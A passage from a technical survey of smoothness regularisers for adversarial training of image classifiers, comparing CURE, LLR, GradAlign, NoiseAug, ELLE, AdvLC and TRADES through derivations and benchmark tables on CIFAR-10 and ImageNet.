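| WideResNet, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE is 4 to 7 points less robust than adversarial training, but it doesn't train on attacked images. The WideResNet had 41.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't seem to explain its robustness.

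The steep line $1 + 50\delta$ is consistent with this because CURE compares gradients of the cross-entropy loss, not of the margin. A gradient-distance penalty on the margin is zero for the line, whose gradient is the same everywhere. With two classes, a margin $m$ and a correct-class probability $p$, the slope of the loss is $-(1-p)\,m'$, which varies even when $m'$ is constant because $p$ changes with the margin. For random neighbours within 8/255, the average squared gradient difference of the loss is about 76 for the steep line and 11 for the rapid sine wave, compared with 0 and 150 for the margin. Using the loss therefore gives the larger penalty to the steep line, which is the vulnerable function.

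### LLR: the worst error of the straight-line prediction

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* penalises the linearity error $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$ itself. The idea came from an experiment that varied the number of PGD steps in adversarial training. With one or two steps, γ grew to around 10 and the final robust accuracy was zero. With four to sixteen steps, γ stayed around 0.1 and robust accuracy stayed at about 46%. The number of steps seemed to matter mainly because too few let the loss become jagged.

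The method, LLR (local linearity regularizer), minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top\nabla L(x)|,$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong. The two penalties match the two terms of the bound on the change in loss, curvature error and slope. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at $x$, and draw a random δ in the epsilon-ball.
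2. Compute the gradient of the linearity error with respect to δ. Up to sign, this is $\nabla L(x+\delta) - \nabla L(x)$, the same difference that CURE penalises.
3. Move δ to increase the error, and pull it back into the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $K$ steps in total.
5. Update the weights on the full objective at the final δ.

The objective contains $\nabla L(x)$, so step 5 needs double backpropagation, and an update takes about $K+3$ passes.

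The slope term turned out to be partly redundant. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* proves that, for the cross-entropy loss,

$$|\delta^\top\nabla L(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + |\varepsilon(\delta)|\big)},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\varepsilon(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Under cross-entropy, then, a small linearity error also limits the slope.

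A short calculation shows where this comes from. Let the logits change by $J\delta + r$ between $x$ and $x+\delta$, where $r$ is the part that a straight line misses. Subtracting the straight-line prediction from the cross-entropy loss leaves

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla L(x) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_i p_i r_i - r_y,$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities at the two points. If the logits are linear in the ball, $r$ is zero and the linearity error *is* the KL divergence between the two outputs. For the steep line, the correct class's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.36 at the edge of the ball, and both quantities equal 0.28. So LLR is to a large extent an output-distance penalty, with an extra term for logits that bend.

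The $1/p_y$ in the bound allows an exception for badly misclassified images, where the loss can rise steeply while the probabilities barely change. If a two-class margin falls from −5 to −7, the loss rises by 2, but the linearity error is only 0.008. LLR therefore does almost nothing to reduce the slope there, although the model already misclassifies the image.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, all four models were WideResNets with a smooth activation, and the strongest attack ran a separate search for every wrong class.

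| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for adversarial training but only 1.9 for LLR, as one would expect if LLR's loss surface is easy to attack well. LLR used ten search steps here, so it saved no computation on CIFAR-10.

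On ImageNet, LLR used two search steps, while adversarial training used 30. At 4/255, LLR had 47.00% robust and 72.70% clean accuracy, compared with 39.70% and 69.20% for adversarial training, and it trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. These accuracies come from the first 1,000 test images and a weaker attack than the one in the last column above. At 16/255, LLR had 6.10% robust accuracy, compared with 6.30% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

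In the test most relevant to the choice of comparison, both methods used two gradient steps per image, and LLR ran without its slope term. Adversarial training had 0.00% robust accuracy and LLR had 44.50%. With one step, LLR reached only 1.60%. In the main experiments, restoring the slope term raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10, with ten search steps, and from 41.30% to 47.00% on ImageNet, with two. The gain may be larger on ImageNet because a model choosing among 1,000 classes gives the correct one a lower probability, which loosens the bound.

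### GradAlign: only the angle between gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead wanted to keep using FGSM training, which takes little compute, and stop it from collapsing. Wong and colleagues had suggested starting FGSM from a random point in the ball and taking a step α of 1.25ε. They thought this worked because it produced more varied training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only postponed the collapse. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget FGSM training could handle from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

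They also tested the idea about variety. Ten-step PGD training restricted to the corners of the ball, which are the only points plain FGSM can reach, gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Their own explanation is that a random start makes perturbations shorter. With $a = \alpha/\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{6}a^3+\tfrac12 a^2+\tfrac13},$$

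which for $a = 1.25$ is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did equally well, at 45.35% compared with 45.60%, while the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. (They stopped all three runs before any collapse.) A shorter perturbation suffers less from curvature, so FGSM's straight-line guess is more accurate.

To see what happens during a collapse, they trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 for 30 epochs and tracked the *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and at a random point in its ball. Near epoch 23, several things changed at once:

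| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss on PGD examples had never exceeded 1.05 times the loss on FGSM examples. Afterwards, gradients at nearby points were almost at right angles, and the direction of the FGSM perturbation was a poor guide to the direction of the PGD perturbation.

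The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The filter's ReLU units were off for most patches of a clean image, but faint noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose that 1% of the units are on for the clean image, that noise raises this to 50%, and that all units have equal weight. The cosine between the two gradients is then $\sqrt{0.01/0.5} \approx 0.14$. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters, so they penalised the misalignment itself:

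$$L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

with η drawn uniformly from the ball. This method, GradAlign, takes about five passes, because the gradient at $x$ also serves the FGSM attack. That is 2.5 times the two passes of FGSM training, and the measured slowdown was about threefold.

The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy under 50-step PGD on 1,000 test images.

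| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD + GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

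GradAlign helps only where training would otherwise collapse. Two-step PGD training doesn't collapse at 8/255, and adding GradAlign to it changed little. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training didn't collapse either, and GradAlign changed its robust accuracy by no more than a point. On house numbers at 12/255, GradAlign prevented the collapse but reached only 24.04%, not far above the 18.50% a model gets by always predicting the most common digit. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, GradAlign reached 44.54%, compared with 42.80% for FGSM with a random start, so the gain doesn't come from masked gradients.

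GradAlign doesn't penalize the size of the gradient. Making every gradient a hundred times longer leaves the cosine unchanged, and a linear two-class model gets no penalty however steep it is, because its gradient always lies along the same line. The cross-entropy argument that answers this objection for CURE and LLR doesn't apply here, because the curvature of the loss changes the length of that gradient but not its direction. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that GradAlign without FGSM examples gave no significant gain in robustness.

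When FGSM examples are already in the loss, ignoring the gradient's size may even be an advantage. Combining FGSM training with each of three penalties gave robust accuracies within a point of one another at 8/255: 46.69% for the squared gradient norm, 47.25% for CURE and 47.58% for GradAlign. At 16/255, they were 13.64%, 25.38% and 28.88%, and the gradient norm's result varied widely between runs. CURE had 4 points more clean accuracy than GradAlign at the larger budget, so neither of those two is clearly better.

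A cosine is also unreliable when gradients are tiny. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GradAlign models at 26/255 with seven penalty weights. Only one weight avoided both a collapse and a constant model, which gives the same answer for every image. With a heavy weight, the model became constant, and so perfectly linear, yet GradAlign's penalty rose to its value for unrelated gradients instead of falling to zero.

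### Comparing logits instead

GradAlign gives a direct test of whether gradients are worth comparing, because one can keep its random neighbour and replace the gradients with outputs. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, did this. Their LogitAlign runs FGSM on the image and on a noisy copy of it, then minimises

$$L(x+\delta_1, y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta_1),\, f(x+\eta+\delta_2)\big).$$

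The label loss applies only to the attacked image, and the divergence compares the model's outputs on that image and on the attacked noisy copy. LogitAlign took about half as long as GradAlign, which compares input gradients, because it needs no double backpropagation. It also prevented the collapse and matched or slightly beat GradAlign's robust accuracy.

Niu and colleagues then removed the comparison too. They replaced the divergence with an ordinary label loss on the noisy copy and gave it more and more of the weight, until training used only

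$$L(x+\eta+\delta_2,\, y).$$

NoiseAug adds random noise to each image, then runs FGSM on the noisy image as if it were the original. In the results below, the noise is uniform between −3ε and 3ε, and time is relative to ordinary training.

| Training | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 45.34% | 42.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 |
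| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.14% | 43.76% | 27.00% | 18.56% | 8 |
| NoiseAug | 48.16% | 44.48% | 29.40% | 21.24% | 2 |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.62% | 47.26% | 32.86% | 25.48% | 11 |

NoiseAug was slightly more robust than GradAlign in a quarter of the time, with nearly identical clean accuracy. Data augmentation alone doesn't explain the benefit, since Cutout, Mixup and CutMix, which blank out or blend parts of images, all ended at 0.00% at 16/255. The size of the noise also matters. At 16/255, noise between −ε and ε averaged 16.36% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so some runs evidently collapsed, while doubling the range gave a stable 28.30%. A random start can't use noise that large because the noise counts towards the perturbation budget, whereas NoiseAug treats it as part of the image.

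NoiseAug also fits poorly with the explanation that a random start works by shortening perturbations, because its FGSM step keeps its full length. It raised gradient alignment even though its objective has no gradient term.

At first sight, this result suggests that the output distance in LogitAlign did nothing and the noise did all the work. That reading is too strong, because a label loss on noisy images already contains an output distance. Average the LLR identity over noise that is symmetric around zero. The slope term cancels, and if the logits are linear over the range of the noise,

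$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,L(x+\eta) = L(x) + \mathbb{E}_\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p').$$

Training on the noisy image with its true label thus includes a KL penalty with a weight of one. NoiseAug also attacks the noisy image, so the formula holds only approximately there, with $x+\delta$ in place of $x$, and only if the noise barely changes the attack. The experiment is good evidence that FGSM training doesn't need a *separate* distance term over 30 epochs, but weak evidence that stable outputs don't matter.

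Noise alone is less reliable when training gets harder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with their own penalty, ELLE, and with N-FGSM, which resembles NoiseAug but uses noise up to 2ε.

| Budget | N-FGSM, 20-step PGD | ELLE, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

An explicit penalty was slightly worse at the usual budget and much safer at large ones.

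### ELLE: linearity from three loss values

On a straight line, the value at any point between two others is the weighted average of their values. ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) penalises departures from this rule:

1. Build an ordinary FGSM example from $x$.
2. Draw two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the epsilon-ball and a random number α between 0 and 1.
3. Take the point between them, $x_c = (1-\alpha)x_a + \alpha x_b$.
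4. Compute the loss at all three points and the squared error
$$E_{\text{lin}} = \big[L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b)\big]^2.$$
5. Update the weights on the loss at the FGSM example plus $\lambda E_{\text{lin}}$.

The penalty contains no input gradient, so it needs no double backpropagation. GradAlign would not get the same advantage from finite differences. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate that estimating its two gradients one input value at a time would take 6,146 loss evaluations per CIFAR-10 image.

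The link to curvature follows from a Taylor expansion around $x_c$, in which the slopes cancel:

$$L(x_c) - (1-\alpha)L(x_a) - \alpha L(x_b) \approx -\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,(x_a-x_b)^\top H\,(x_a-x_b).$$

In one dimension, with slope $a$ and curvature $c$, ELLE's penalty averaged over the random points is $c^2\epsilon^4/112.5$. The squared output difference at a random neighbour was $a^2\epsilon^2/3 + c^2\epsilon^4/20$, so ELLE drops the slope term and keeps a smaller version of the curvature term. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, $\epsilon^4$ is about one in a million, which explains why suitable values of λ are between 4,000 and 20,000.

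Like LLR's penalty, this one becomes a comparison of probabilities when the logits are linear. The quantity inside the square is then, up to sign,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,p_a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,p_b).$$

ELLE therefore discourages steep logits to some extent, even though it ignores the slope of the loss.

A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ = 0, raises λ to its maximum whenever $E_{\text{lin}}$ is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and then lets λ decay. This works because $E_{\text{lin}}$ jumps when the collapse happens.

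Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the penalties on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 30 epochs of FGSM training. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.

| Penalty | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR (random neighbour) | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
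| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD, no penalty | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

The LLR row is not a fair test of LLR, because this version picks a random neighbour instead of searching for the worst one. The other penalties differ in robust accuracy by less than 2 points at 8/255 and less than 1 point at 16/255. At 16/255 they differ more in clean accuracy, where ELLE is 7 points above CURE and 15 above GradAlign, though GradAlign's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points. None of the penalties brought FGSM training within 6 points of PGD training at that budget.

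ELLE's main advantage is speed. Training took 5.06 minutes with plain FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE and GradAlign both need about five passes, but ELLE can send its three extra points through the network in the same batch as the FGSM example, while GradAlign's double backpropagation has to run its steps one after another. ELLE's small overhead probably depends on the GPU having spare capacity, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues name the extra memory as ELLE's main limitation. Larger images or batches would narrow the gap between ELLE and GradAlign.

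On ImageNet, ELLE-A lowered robust accuracy from 42.61% to 41.49% at 2/255, where FGSM training doesn't collapse, but raised it from 5.23% to 12.40% at 8/255. Like GradAlign, ELLE depends on the FGSM examples. On SVHN at 12/255, its robust accuracy was 32.17% with them and 5.07% without them.

### Asking for constancy or for linearity

An output distance is smallest when the output doesn't change in the ball, so it asks for local constancy. A gradient distance or a linearity error is smallest when the loss follows a straight line, so it asks for local linearity. The three example functions show what each request catches when the penalty uses the cross-entropy loss, with random neighbours at 8/255 except in the LLR column, which takes the worst case:

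| Margin at distance δ | Squared loss difference | Squared gradient difference | GradAlign, $1-\cos$ | LLR's γ | ELLE's $E_{\text{lin}}$ | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + 50\delta$ | 0.08 | 76 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 | No |
| $1 + 0.01\sin(1000\delta)$ | 0.000004 | 11 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.000006 | Yes |
| 1, dropping to −1 beyond δ = 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 away from the step | undefined, as both gradients are zero | 1 | 0.01 | No |

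The squared loss difference, γ and $E_{\text{lin}}$ all give the two vulnerable functions a larger penalty than the robust one. Both columns computed only from gradients miss the plateau, and GradAlign penalises only the sine wave. LLR's value for the plateau is the true maximum, but in practice its search would find the step only if the random start landed beyond it, because the search follows a gradient difference that is zero on the flat part.

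Requiring constant outputs is too strict for images that the model classifies with a large margin. If the margin falls from 10 to 5 within the ball, no attack succeeds, yet the squared margin difference is 25, ten times the worst case for the steep line. The KL divergence penalizes this drop much less, at 0.006. The requirement can be too weak for images near the decision boundary. An image with a margin of 0.1 changes class if the margin drops by 0.15, but the squared difference is only 0.02. The label loss has to move such images away from the boundary.

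A linearity penalty is too weak when nothing else in the objective limits the slope of the loss. The experiments without attacked images support this. GradAlign gave almost no robustness and ELLE very little, while CURE and LLR, whose neighbours follow the gradient or come from a search, gave a good deal. Linearity is the right property to require when training uses a single-step attack. If the loss is close to linear, FGSM finds nearly the worst point in the ball, and training on the label loss at that point then reduces the slope. The model can still respond to changes in the input, as long as the response is predictable from the gradient.

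FGSM also doesn't always need the loss to be linear. For logistic regression, for example, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation even though the loss is curved. ELLE and CURE would still penalise that curvature, and the model could reduce the penalty only by shrinking its weights. This pressure to shrink weights may partly explain why heavily regularised models trained at large perturbation budgets end up predicting the same class for every image.

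Constancy and local linearity are overlapping requirements. If the loss changes by at most $c$ anywhere in the ball, the error that ELLE squares is at most $2c$, so a nearly constant loss is also nearly linear in ELLE's sense. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accordingly describe GAT and NuAT, two single-step methods that compare logits, as enforcing a special case of local linearity. Conversely, the KL identity means that if the cross-entropy loss and the logits are both linear in the input, the probabilities are nearly constant.

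## Measured effects on the loss surface, robustness and clean accuracy

Studies of smoothness penalties mostly report accuracy and training time without measuring whether the loss became smoother. Li and Spratling also measured smoothness. They trained the same network with each of six penalties and recorded slope, curvature, robust accuracy and training time. Their measurements also suggest why robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training.

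### Measuring slope, curvature and attack strength

The slope measure is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Multiplying it by ε gives the rise in loss that FGSM would cause if the loss were linear in the input. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual budget of ε = 8/255, a slope of 48 means a rise of about 1.5.

Their measure of curvature is the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$, averaged over 2,000 images. On a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each region of the input space, so almost everywhere

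$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ the vector of class probabilities. The same matrix appears in the small-change formula for the KL divergence. On these networks, the measure therefore records how quickly the probabilities change around an image, and misses how sharply the logits bend at the borders between regions. Li and Spratling checked it against gradient alignment and against the curvature of an otherwise identical network with smooth activations. All three followed the same trend during adversarial training. That makes the measure a good guide to how one model changes over time, but a less certain one for ranking models trained in different ways.

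They also measured how strong the training attack is, compared with 50-step PGD:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+\delta) - L(x)}{L(x+\delta^*) - L(x)}\right],$$

where δ is the training perturbation and δ* the one that 50-step PGD finds. In the two-pixel example, FGSM changes the loss by −1 and the best perturbation changes it by 3, so FGSM's effectiveness is −1/3.

The attack's effectiveness matters because adversarial training reduces a gradient only where the attack exploits it. Suppose the loss rises with a pixel's value. If the attack raises that pixel, the slope adds to the training loss, so the weight update makes the slope smaller. If the attack lowers the pixel to exploit curvature, the slope subtracts from the training loss, so the update makes the slope larger.

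### Why robust accuracy falls on test images

Li and Spratling trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Under both ordinary and adversarial training, an attack's effect on the loss grew steadily larger on test images than on training images. They concluded that robust overfitting also occurs in ordinary training, where it doesn't show up in robust accuracy because that is near zero on both sets of images.

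This led them to blame the minimisation of the clean loss, which is part of adversarial training because the loss on an attacked image is the clean loss plus whatever the attack adds. They tested the idea by training on

$$L(x+\delta) - \alpha L(x).$$

As α rose from 0 to 1, the gap between the adversarial losses on training and test images shrank. Adding a penalty on the squared gradient norm to ordinary training also shrank the gap, and a heavier penalty shrank it more.

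Both results could be due to underfitting. At α = 1, a model that gives the same output for every input already has zero loss, so the gap can close because the model fits its training images worse. A heavy gradient penalty can close it for the same reason. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they can't explain why minimising the clean loss leads to robust overfitting.

Their evidence for a second cause is stronger. During adversarial training, curvature rose and the training attack became less effective. To test whether a weaker attack raises curvature, they took perturbations from 20-step PGD and weakened them, either by shrinking them or by flipping the signs of a random share of the pixel changes. They then trained a robust model on the weakened examples for one epoch. The weaker the examples, the higher the curvature afterwards. FGSM and ten-step PGD were also less effective on models with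 higher curvature, and FGSM lost more effectiveness, so rising curvature and a weakening attack reinforce each other.

Robust overfitting usually starts around the first cut in the learning rate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves, under some assumptions, that training with a large enough learning rate biases a model towards low input curvature. Cutting the learning rate would weaken that bias, which could explain the overfitting, but this link is a conjecture.

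### AdvLC: penalising only the largest logit differences

If rising curvature drives robust overfitting, an output-distance penalty should help. Li and Spratling designed one that adds very little computation, Adversarial Logits Consistency (AdvLC). Each update goes as follows:

1. Build the training perturbation δ with FGSM or PGD, as usual.
2. Run the model on $x$ and on $x+\delta$, and take the absolute difference between the two values of each logit.
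3. Rank all the differences in the batch and keep the largest 10%. With 100 images and ten classes, this keeps 100 of the 1,000 differences.
4. Update the weights on the loss at $x+\delta$ plus λ times the sum of the differences kept.

Step 3 ignores small logit differences because forcing every logit to stay exactly the same lowers accuracy. Suppose a batch has two images and three classes, and the logit differences are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 for the first image and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the second. If training keeps the largest third of the differences, the penalty is 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2, and the second image gets no penalty. A squared distance behaves similarly without ranking, since the same two differences make up 95% of the sum of squares.

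### Smoother models are not always more robust

Li and Spratling trained a PreActResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The single-step baseline is NoiseAug, which adds random noise to each image before FGSM. They tuned the strength of every penalty by grid search. For CURE, they used the full FGSM point as the neighbour because it worked better than the original setting.

Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under five-step PGD, and "end" is the final model. Slope and curvature are measured for the final model on test images.

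| Training | Robust, best | Robust, end | Slope | Curvature | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step baseline | 41.77% | 34.19% | 48.00 | 0.230 | 0.047 |
| + gradient-norm penalty | 43.96% | 35.98% | 25.04 | 0.059 | 0.130 |
| + CURE | 44.18% | 39.33% | 18.87 | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| + GradAlign | 41.03% | 33.95% | 34.50 | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| + LogitAlign | 43.72% | 38.38% | 28.72 | 0.054 | 0.095 |
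| + Consistency | 45.70% | 43.53% | 17.48 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| + AdvLC | 47.07% | 42.71% | 20.14 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Ten-step PGD, no penalty | 46.50% | 40.42% | 30.90 | 0.117 | 0.326 |

All six penalties made the loss smoother by both measures. Smoother models tended to be more robust. Across the seven single-step rows, low slope has a rank correlation of 0.89 with robust accuracy at the end of training, and low curvature has one of 0.86.

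A flatter loss did not always come with greater robustness, though. CURE produced the lowest curvature of all, and a lower slope than AdvLC, yet AdvLC was about 3 points more robust at both checkpoints. GradAlign cut curvature by two thirds without making the model more robust. The PGD-trained model had more than six times CURE's curvature and was still more robust than CURE. Li and Spratling's benchmark supports only a tendency for flatter losses to go with greater robustness, although *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) cites them for the view that a flatter loss implies greater robustness.

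Logit size may partly explain the exceptions. Dividing all the logits by ten changes no decision, but on an image where a two-class model has a margin of 2, it cuts the slope of the loss by a factor of about 2.6 and the curvature by a factor of about 42. The two measures don't correct for this, so a penalty can look effective partly because it makes the model less confident.

The ranking also depends on the checkpoint. AdvLC leads at the best checkpoint, but Consistency is 0.8 points ahead at the end of training. AdvLC ranks first at both only when combined with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the model's weights over many epochs. This combination scored 48.96% at its best and 48.14% at the end. Li and Spratling didn't combine Consistency with weight averaging, so the comparison is uneven. They also chose the best checkpoint using the test images, which slightly inflates every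 figure in the "best" column.

AdvLC's clearest advantage is its speed. It adds 15% to the time of single-step training, whereas Consistency doubles it and CURE and GradAlign more than triple it. AdvLC was also the only penalty that made single-step training outperform unpenalised PGD training at the best checkpoint, and it did so in a sixth of the time.

When Li and Spratling added the same penalties to ten-step PGD training, the three that act on gradients did not raise the best robust accuracy. The gradient-norm penalty gave 46.45%, CURE 46.24% and GradAlign 45.01%, against 46.50% for PGD alone. Consistency and AdvLC did raise it, to 48.11% and 48.73%. Gradient penalties therefore seem to help mainly by making a weak attack work better.

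AdvLC also raised robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, from 19.74% to 22.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 44.71% to 43.93%. The attack was a strong version of PGD with five random starts, because AutoAttack needed more memory than was available.

### The choice of distance matters little

Li and Spratling then changed only the distance in AdvLC. The nuclear norm in the table is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

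| Distance | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, end | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single-step baseline) | 83.51% | 41.77% | 34.19% | 0.230 |
| L1 (sum of absolute logit differences) | 81.09% | 46.01% | 40.04% | 0.146 |
| KL divergence | 80.83% | 46.29% | 41.12% | 0.075 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 81.18% | 46.69% | 41.75% | 0.061 |
| Nuclear norm | 80.82% | 46.52% | 42.51% | 0.062 |
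| Squared L2 | 80.73% | 47.00% | 41.73% | 0.058 |
| Largest 10% of differences (AdvLC) | 81.06% | 47.07% | 42.71% | 0.049 |

Adding any of these distances raised the best robust accuracy by at least 4.2 points, and the strongest and weakest differ by only 1.1 points. Even the L1 distance beat Consistency and every gradient penalty at the best checkpoint. Most of AdvLC's benefit thus comes from comparing the logits at the image with those at the training adversarial example. Ranking the differences adds a little, mainly compared with plain L1. Squared L2 came close to the ranked distance, as expected, because squaring already concentrates the penalty on the largest differences. However, it was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points at the end of training.

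### The price in clean accuracy

Every distance in the table also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES around this trade-off, starting from the observation that robust error is the sum of two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that have a point on the other side of the decision boundary within ε. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so the decomposition is easy to apply to published results. These are the errors for four of Li and Spratling's single-step models at their best checkpoints:

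| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step baseline | 16.49% | 41.74% | 58.23% |
| + CURE | 18.68% | 37.14% | 55.82% |
| + Consistency | 18.79% | 35.51% | 54.30% |
| + AdvLC | 18.94% | 33.99% | 52.93% |

The three penalties raised natural error by almost the same amount, 2.2 to 2.5 points, but AdvLC reduced boundary error by 7.8 points and CURE by only 4.6.

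Zhang and colleagues also proved that an output-distance penalty bounds the boundary error from above. With two classes, labelled −1 and 1, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the model's decision. Their penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big),$$

where φ is a decreasing function with $\phi(0) = 1$, such as the hinge loss. If a correctly classified image has a neighbour on the other side of the boundary, then $f(x)f(x') \le 0$ there and φ is at least 1. Each such image adds at least 1 to the total and no image adds less than zero, so the average is at least the boundary error.

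They also proved that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution, and tested how tight their bound is on handwritten 1s and 3s. The two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value. The test is weak evidence of how tight the bound is on CIFAR-10, where the errors are far larger.

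The loss in clean accuracy depends on the method. Li and Spratling also tested KDSA, which trains a model to match two earlier versions of itself, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. On the single-step baseline, KDSA produced about the same slope and curvature as AdvLC, but its clean accuracy was 84.40%, above the baseline's 83.51%. Its robust accuracy was 43.77%, 3.3 points below AdvLC's. With PGD training, KDSA had 3 points more clean accuracy than AdvLC and was only 0.8 points less robust. The reported training times don't include training the two earlier versions.

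### Should the output be constant at all?

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that constant outputs are the wrong target. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, point out that the true class probabilities can change within the epsilon-ball. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 for a blurry image and 0.8 for a neighbour. The usual robust objective compares the model's output at the neighbour with the true probability at the original image. A model that outputs the true probability everywhere therefore gets a KL penalty of 0.105 for this pair, which it can avoid only by outputting a wrong probability for the neighbour.

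Pang and colleagues replace this objective with one that they call SCORE, which compares the model's output at each neighbour with the true probability at that same neighbour. A perfectly accurate model then has zero robust error. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so they relate SCORE to the usual objective instead. For any distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

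$$\big|R_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}} + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p(y|x),\, p(y|x')\big).$$

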